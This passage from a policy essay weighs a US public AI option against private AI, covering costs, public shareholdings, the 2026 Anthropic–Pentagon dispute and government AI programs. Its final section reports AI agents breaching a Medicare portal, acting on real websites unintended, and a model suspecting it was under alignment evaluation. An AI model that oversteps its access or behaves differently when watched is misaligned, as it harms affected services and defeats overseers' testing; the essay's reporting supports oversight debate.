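His better argument is that utilities have to stay near their customers and AI companies do not. A company that disliked American rules could look for space, power and cooling in another country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data center investment and found that the wait for power matters most to where companies build, ahead of energy costs and tax incentives. Rules about ownership and fair pricing would not lengthen that wait, so they may not drive many data centers away. Congress could also apply the rules to any company that sells to Americans, wherever its computers are, so that a company would have to give up the American market to escape them. Researchers and headquarters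 could still move, and new companies might start elsewhere.

### Cost, speed and the precedents

Sitaraman and Pascal expect critics to say that public AI would cost too much, take too long and duplicate what companies already have. They answer that it would complement private AI, work on problems that companies neglect, and give the government a system it could rely on. As government precedents, they cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, the creation of the internet, and Operation Warp Speed, which produced Covid-19 vaccines.

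This is a fair answer to the redundancy objection. If the government wants protection against a supplier that refuses to cooperate, it has to own a backup that looks redundant until it is needed. A free model could run on that backup, but an intelligence agency might reasonably refuse to depend on a Chinese one. That concern is a better argument for a government-trained model than any in the paper, and the model would not have to be the best available.

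Precedents help answer the objection that the government would be too slow to build a public AI option. The government can move fast when it treats a project as urgent and funds it accordingly. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, and Apollo put people on the moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it.

They are much less helpful on cost. Myers West reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026, or about $1.45 billion a day. The $750 million fund behind Dodge's pilot would cover half a day of that spending. The Apollo program cost more than $250 billion in today's money. Spread over ten years, a program on that scale would have a yearly budget of less than 4 percent of the roughly $700 billion the four companies expect to spend in 2026. It could buy a substantial public cloud,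 but it could not keep up with the leading laboratories for long.

The precedents also don't show that government should do the work itself. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, Grumman built the lunar lander, and private companies developed the Covid-19 vaccines. In each case the government set the goal and paid, and contractors did much of the work. That is closer to the partnerships Lockwood defends than to the in-house development Sitaraman and Pascal prefer.

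Lockwood objects that the government led in these fields because there was no profit in them. He overstates this, since vaccines are profitable, but he is right about the atomic bomb and the moon landings. No private company was competing with the Manhattan Project for physicists to build its own bomb, whereas a government AI laboratory today would compete for staff and chips with some of the richest companies in the world.

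### Public control in other forms

Some people who share VPA's aims would pursue them differently. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, released its own paper on public AI alongside VPA's in September 2024. As the Economic Security Project summarizes it, Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman want a network of projects that serve the public at every stage of AI development, for example by collecting voice data in more languages and giving start-ups grants and tools. Government would be one partner among several. Unlike a federal cloud, Mozilla's version could start without an act of Congress and survive a hostile administration. But it lacks computing power. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that a published model is useless to most people without the means to run and adapt it. A public cloud would supply what Mozilla's projects most need, so the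 two plans fit together well.

#### Public shareholdings

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. As the Cato Institute (2026) describes it, his bill would make them pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. According to the People's Policy Project (2026), Sanders also argues that AI companies owe something in return because they trained their models on everyone's writing, and that the resulting fund could pay dividends or support the welfare state.

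Sam Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50 percent, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press. President Trump, whose administration had already taken a 10 percent stake in Intel, spoke of a "partnership with the American public". OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake.

Unlike a public option, a shareholding would give the public money. The usual model is Alaska's oil fund, which is worth $91 billion and will pay each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). AI stock of the same value would provide less per person, because the US has far more people than Alaska. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American, and a 50 percent stake would be worth about $1,500 each. A fund would normally pay out only a small part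 of that value each year.

Sanders's plan would also give the government votes in the leading laboratories, which neither a public option nor a small non-voting stake would do. But none of the shareholding plans would give the government an AI system of its own.

Public shareholdings in AI companies would give the government a financial reason to regulate those companies gently. Sanders and Schneier (2026) make this objection from the left in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Nathan Sanders is not the senator). They note that Norway's fund holds large stakes in oil companies but hasn't made them greener. They would tax AI companies to raise money and build a public option to influence how companies behave. They also suspect that AI billionaires accept public shareholdings because they expect to gain more from favorable policy than they give up.

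*Equity as Tribute*, an economic model of such deals, complicates that suspicion. In the model, both sides know that a government with shares will regulate more softly, and they price the shares accordingly. A government with enough bargaining power can therefore get the shares for nothing, and it can increase its power by first threatening the company with harsher policy. An owner's consent therefore doesn't show whether the owner gains. Either way, owning shares affects the government's incentives as a regulator. A government that owned half of Nvidia would lose money if a separation rule reduced Nvidia's value, so large shareholdings would undermine the regulatory half of VPA's program.

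Michael Bloomberg (2026), in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea*, attacks the shareholding plans on similar grounds. He predicts favoritism, bailouts and propaganda, and he would raise any missing revenue through the tax code. Although he is writing about stakes in private companies, his worry about a regulator with an interest in the industry also applies to VPA's plan in a milder form, because the government would run a cloud while writing the rules for Amazon's. VPA could deal with this by proposing separate agencies for the two jobs, consistent with its own belief in structural separation.

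#### Nationalization after a crash

In August 2026 Schneier and Sanders went further than they had in June, arguing that the United States should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide the companies will never be profitable enough. Under this proposal, the companies' research would continue in something like a national laboratory, and their computing would become a regulated utility, perhaps under local or regional ownership.

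This would give the public working frontier models and the teams that made them, which a public option would take years to build, if it could build them at all. The government would also control what the laboratories did next. However, it would have to keep the staff, and Schneier and Sanders want to bring pay into line with the civil service. Anyone unhappy with that could leave for whichever private laboratories survived, so Lockwood's objection about hiring would apply to the people who made the companies worth saving.

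Nationalization would also remove two of the main private competitors and make the government responsible for their losses. Thierer's warnings about political control would apply in full, since the same officials could oversee both ChatGPT and Claude. Ramzanali's plan for a crash is more modest, since it would leave the model developers to find new investors or fail. The government would get a cloud that could run anyone's model, but it would not acquire a frontier model.

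## What the evidence shows on the disputed facts

### Is dependence on a few companies dangerous?

Sitaraman and Pascal warned in 2024 that a supplier might refuse to cooperate with the government, using an example from satellite internet. Lockwood asked whether an AI company had ever done so, and in February 2026 one did. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts neither side disputed.

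American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do.

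These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. (Dodge wants to use the same law to buy chips.) Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

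Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude.

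#### How hard Claude was to replace

Claude was part of Maven, a data platform that the software company Palantir runs for the military, and of other contractors' systems. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still testing replacements on classified systems in June. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude by September 10 (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon finished more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). The switch took about seven months.

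Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI had no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The military now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. But Sankar sells the platform and Michael had led the failed negotiations, so neither had much reason to report problems. An independent audit of what slowed down or broke during those seven months would be much better evidence.

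The episode was also milder than the one Sitaraman and Pascal feared. Anthropic did not cut anyone off, and Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic could not have shut Claude down anyway, because a developer cannot alter a model or turn it off once the military has a copy on its own or a contractor's servers. Anthropic could only withhold new versions, which would leave the military with a model that slowly went out of date but would not cut off service during an attack, as Musk could with Starlink.

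A cloud provider has more power than that, because it can turn off the machines. This supports VPA's emphasis on a public cloud, but the 2026 dispute was about a model, and no cloud provider refused anything.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. His remedy was to use several private suppliers, which seems to have worked because the leading models are close substitutes. Sitaraman and Pascal were therefore right about the danger, but the case is weaker evidence for the public option they propose. The argument for one would be stronger if every leading developer, or a cloud provider, refused the same request. The government would then need its own system, though an open model on government computers might be enough.

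#### Where the dispute stands

The courts disagree. On August 27 Judge Lin struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude. She also noted that agencies were still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, and that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

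On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The majority read a 2018 procurement law to cover any risk that a supplier may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

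On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Vincent reported on October 21 that seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling put every defense contractor at risk. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree to rehear the case. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

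Henderson also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. If the ruling stands, few suppliers will want to refuse those demands, and the government will have less need for a public option to protect itself from them.

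#### Whose limits protected rights?

The dispute complicates VPA's claim that public control is safer for people's rights, because the government wanted to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons while a private company wanted to keep them.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument. Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how the military behaves. "All lawful uses" would still have excluded illegal surveillance, but that exclusion would offer little protection if Anthropic was right that the law has not caught up with AI.

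Anthropic was able to refuse publicly, sue, and win in at least one court. If the government had built the model itself, there would have been no supplier to object. Its engineers could have resigned or complained internally, but the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. VPA proposes privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. Congress would need to enact them before an agency had its own capable model, because the agency would have strong reasons to resist them afterwards.

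### Can government build and staff it?

Sitaraman and Parek sort government AI programs into four approaches:

- **Outsourced provision.** The government gets computing power or models from private companies and makes them available to the public.
- **Networked collaboration.** The government pays universities and research institutes to build AI resources, and they largely run themselves.
- **State-corporate fusion.** The government works through state-owned companies and investment funds, as China does.
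- **Public options.** The government creates and runs AI resources itself, as VPA proposes.

By this classification, the United States has plenty of public AI but very little in the way of a public option.

#### The American programs

NAIRR is outsourced provision, since most of what it offers researchers comes from donors such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but is becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) has given the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center for it, as Bruch (2026) reports. That is $7 million a year for coordination and management. The money cannot buy infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore still depends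 on computers owned by others.

In August 2026 NSF also announced $100 million for regional AI computing hubs, which state and local governments will develop with universities, companies and charities. The full amount would buy about 3,300 chips at $30,000 each.

The Energy Department's plan, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), was larger. The White House requested $455 million for it, and a Senate bill that never passed would have authorized $2.4 billion a year. In November 2025 President Trump instead launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order directs the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data and use them to train scientific models. NSF has joined the mission too, according to *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*.

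Genesis is the closest thing the federal government has to VPA's proposal, but companies are deeply involved. The department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Its largest planned machine, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. It is supposed to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, which would make it four times the size of the pilot Dodge's plan could pay for. Sitaraman and Pascal would probably object to Oracle's role, but Solstice suggests the government can get a large machine quickly if it accepts a private partner.

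#### The states and Switzerland

New York's Empire AI is a networked collaboration in which the state, several universities and private donors have committed about $500 million to a shared computing center at the University at Buffalo. Scientists at the member universities guide technical decisions. The state chose Buffalo partly for its hydropower and partly to spread the benefits of AI beyond New York City. The first machine started work in 2024 with 96 Nvidia chips, and the second was designed to have 288. These machines are tiny by commercial standards, but they give university researchers computing power they could not afford alone.

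California's plan, CalCompute, would be closer to a true public option, but so far it is evidence only of political interest. It would create a public cloud for research and other uses in the public interest. A 2025 state law sets up a group to design it, with a report due by January 1, 2027, but the work depends on the legislature providing money.

Switzerland has gone furthest toward a public model. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, along with its training data and methods. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in more than 1,000 languages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a useful model from start to finish. It was competitive with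 other fully open models but well behind the best commercial ones.

#### What the money can buy

Five cloud companies expect to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, roughly 1,500 times the $455 million requested for FASST. The comparison is a little unfair because the companies are also building for their cloud customers and for products unrelated to frontier training. But even a small fraction of their spending would far exceed the request.

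For frontier training, the gap is close to decisive. How much a developer must spend depends on what its rivals spend, and a model that was at the frontier last year may be ordinary now. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and token. For the larger Apertus model:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 80 times as many as Apertus. A government that wanted to keep up would also have to repeat the expense with each new generation of models.

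Research is different because the amount of computing a project needs doesn't depend on how much Google spends. Suppose an hour on one chip costs $3 and a typical university project needs 10,000 hours. Then $455 million would support about 15,000 projects. Government services can be cheaper still. If using a model to read a veteran's benefits claim cost $1 in computing, three million claims would cost $3 million. The hard part would be making the system accurate and connecting it to the department's records, which depends more on good staff than on chips.

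#### Whether the staff would come and stay

The federal government has a poor recent record of keeping technical staff. The US Digital Service, the model for VPA's proposed AI service, became the US DOGE Service on the first day of Trump's second term, and some of its engineers resigned rather than work on the new administration's cuts. A few weeks later the government closed 18F, another in-house technology team. Lockwood worried mainly about pay, but a public AI team would also have to survive a change of president.

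The same administration later announced, in December 2025, a US Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms, much like the appointments Sitaraman and Eyre had proposed. How many of them stay and what they build will be a fairer test of VPA's staffing plan than a comparison with OpenAI salaries.

One official's complaint to Vincent helps VPA's case. The official pays for Claude at home and reported getting as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil has some of the best commercial models, but the official could not use it to build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect it to an inbox. The Pentagon had bought good models without making them very useful, a kind of problem in-house engineers could fix.

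The evidence favors a public cloud for research and government work, and perhaps a modest public model, but weighs against a government laboratory at the frontier on anything like current budgets. It is still unknown whether a public cloud would also save money. Finding out would require comparing the full cost of an hour on a chip in Buffalo or at Argonne, including staff and idle time, with what Amazon charges for the same work.

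### Would officials handle dangerous systems better?

Sitaraman and Pascal want officials to be the first to deal with a very dangerous AI system. Incidents disclosed in 2026 give this position some new support. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

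A closed facility of the kind Sitaraman and Pascal describe would have prevented any incident that happened because a model under test could reach the internet, but a company can build one too.

Commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns, however. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the results itself, and it released a successor in November.

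#### The government's own record

Sitaraman and Pascal point to the government's experience with nuclear weapons, disease samples and secrets, but it has had serious failures with all three. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had taken background-check records and other personal data on 21.5 million people.

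The most relevant failure is probably the leak of the National Security Agency's hacking tools. North Korean hackers used one of them in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Like a hacking tool, an AI model is a file that a thief can copy and use anywhere. The government has kept its nuclear weapons from thieves for eighty years, but a warhead is much harder to steal than a file. This shows that moving a model into a government building would not make it safe, though it doesn't show that AI companies would do better against a foreign intelligence service.

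The government has done better at testing other people's models. In 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But government testers face the same limits as companies. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside tests. Neither institute needed to own a frontier laboratory to do this work.

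The Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic is less encouraging. The military and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the four-page memo behind the designation did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden bias or a decline in performance. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but the memo came from Michael, who had just spent three months negotiating with the company. Although the D.C. Circuit was satisfied with the government's reasons under the other law, the process was not a good example of impartial risk assessment.

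A government laboratory would have the same conflict of interest if the officials who wanted to use a system also decided whether it was safe. The evidence favors independent testers with the power to delay a release or a military deployment, whoever built the model. It does not yet show whether officials or companies have more accidents with AI. Comparing them would require the Pentagon to report its failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to report theirs, but many of the most important systems are classified.
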